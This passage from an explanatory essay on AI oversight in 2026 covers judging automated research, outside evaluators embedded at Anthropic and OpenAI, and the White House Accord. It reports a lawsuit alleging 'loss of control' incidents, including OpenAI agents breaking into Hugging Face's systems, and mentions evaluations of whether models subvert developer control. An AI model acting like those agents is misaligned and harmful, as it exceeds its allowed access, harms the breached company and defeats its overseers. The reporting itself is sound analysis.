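- 0.5³, or about 13% of the time, when the judge guesses,
- 0.6³, or about 22%, with the best model from the August test, and
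- 0.77³, or about 46%, with human experts.

Even the experts miss the best proposal more than half the time, so the trouble isn't only with AI. When ideas can be tested, a judge doesn't always need to find the best one, because researchers can try several and see which work. But nobody can test some questions before building a superintelligence, such as whether a method will still work on one. For those questions, there may be no second check on a poor choice.

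The newer models in Wang's rerun were more capable in most other ways, so skill at judging research doesn't automatically improve with other abilities. If it lags, companies could have a lot of automated research and little idea which of it to trust. One small benchmark can't establish that this will happen, but it is a reason not to count research output as progress.

### Rivals and regulators

Developers have less control than the comparison suggests, because each can decide only what it trains itself. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, during an outside assessment of his company, Anthropic, by METR. KSL reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even the head of a leading developer may want a general slowdown that the company won't start alone.

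Governments can bind all the developers in their territory, and have begun to take an interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a lawsuit comes after the event, so it can't assess a superintelligence's safety in advance, as STUK did for Onkalo.

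### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are the closest thing AI has to a separate judge. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic has so far gone further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with the lowest tier of access still need the company's approval to publish.

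These terms came out of a dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

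Redactions can still prevent readers from checking an evaluator's judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Even so, KSL reports that METR could say Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's work was speeding up, which outsiders couldn't have established from that report alone.

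OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. They are narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; restricted contact with employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run, not the broad survey METR had proposed |
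| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But evaluators don't have access to the company's internal messages, and Apollo staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen access over time. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own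 safety commitments.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses one useful protection that Apollo won, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

Evaluators also have trouble keeping up. Two METR staff and another researcher spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, though they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Outside judges may therefore depend on the same technology they are judging, much as developers do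 in bootstrapping.

Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, whatever the contract says about independence.

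The announced agreements cover what evaluators may see and publish. Unlike STUK, the evaluators have no stated power to delay the next step.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

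1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Six major companies accepted the Accord's terms at once, which partly answers the objection that one developer can't bind its rivals. But the Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. It covers how companies check their systems, but doesn't require them to solve alignment before building more capable ones. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company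 can therefore choose who judges it and how.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to check against.
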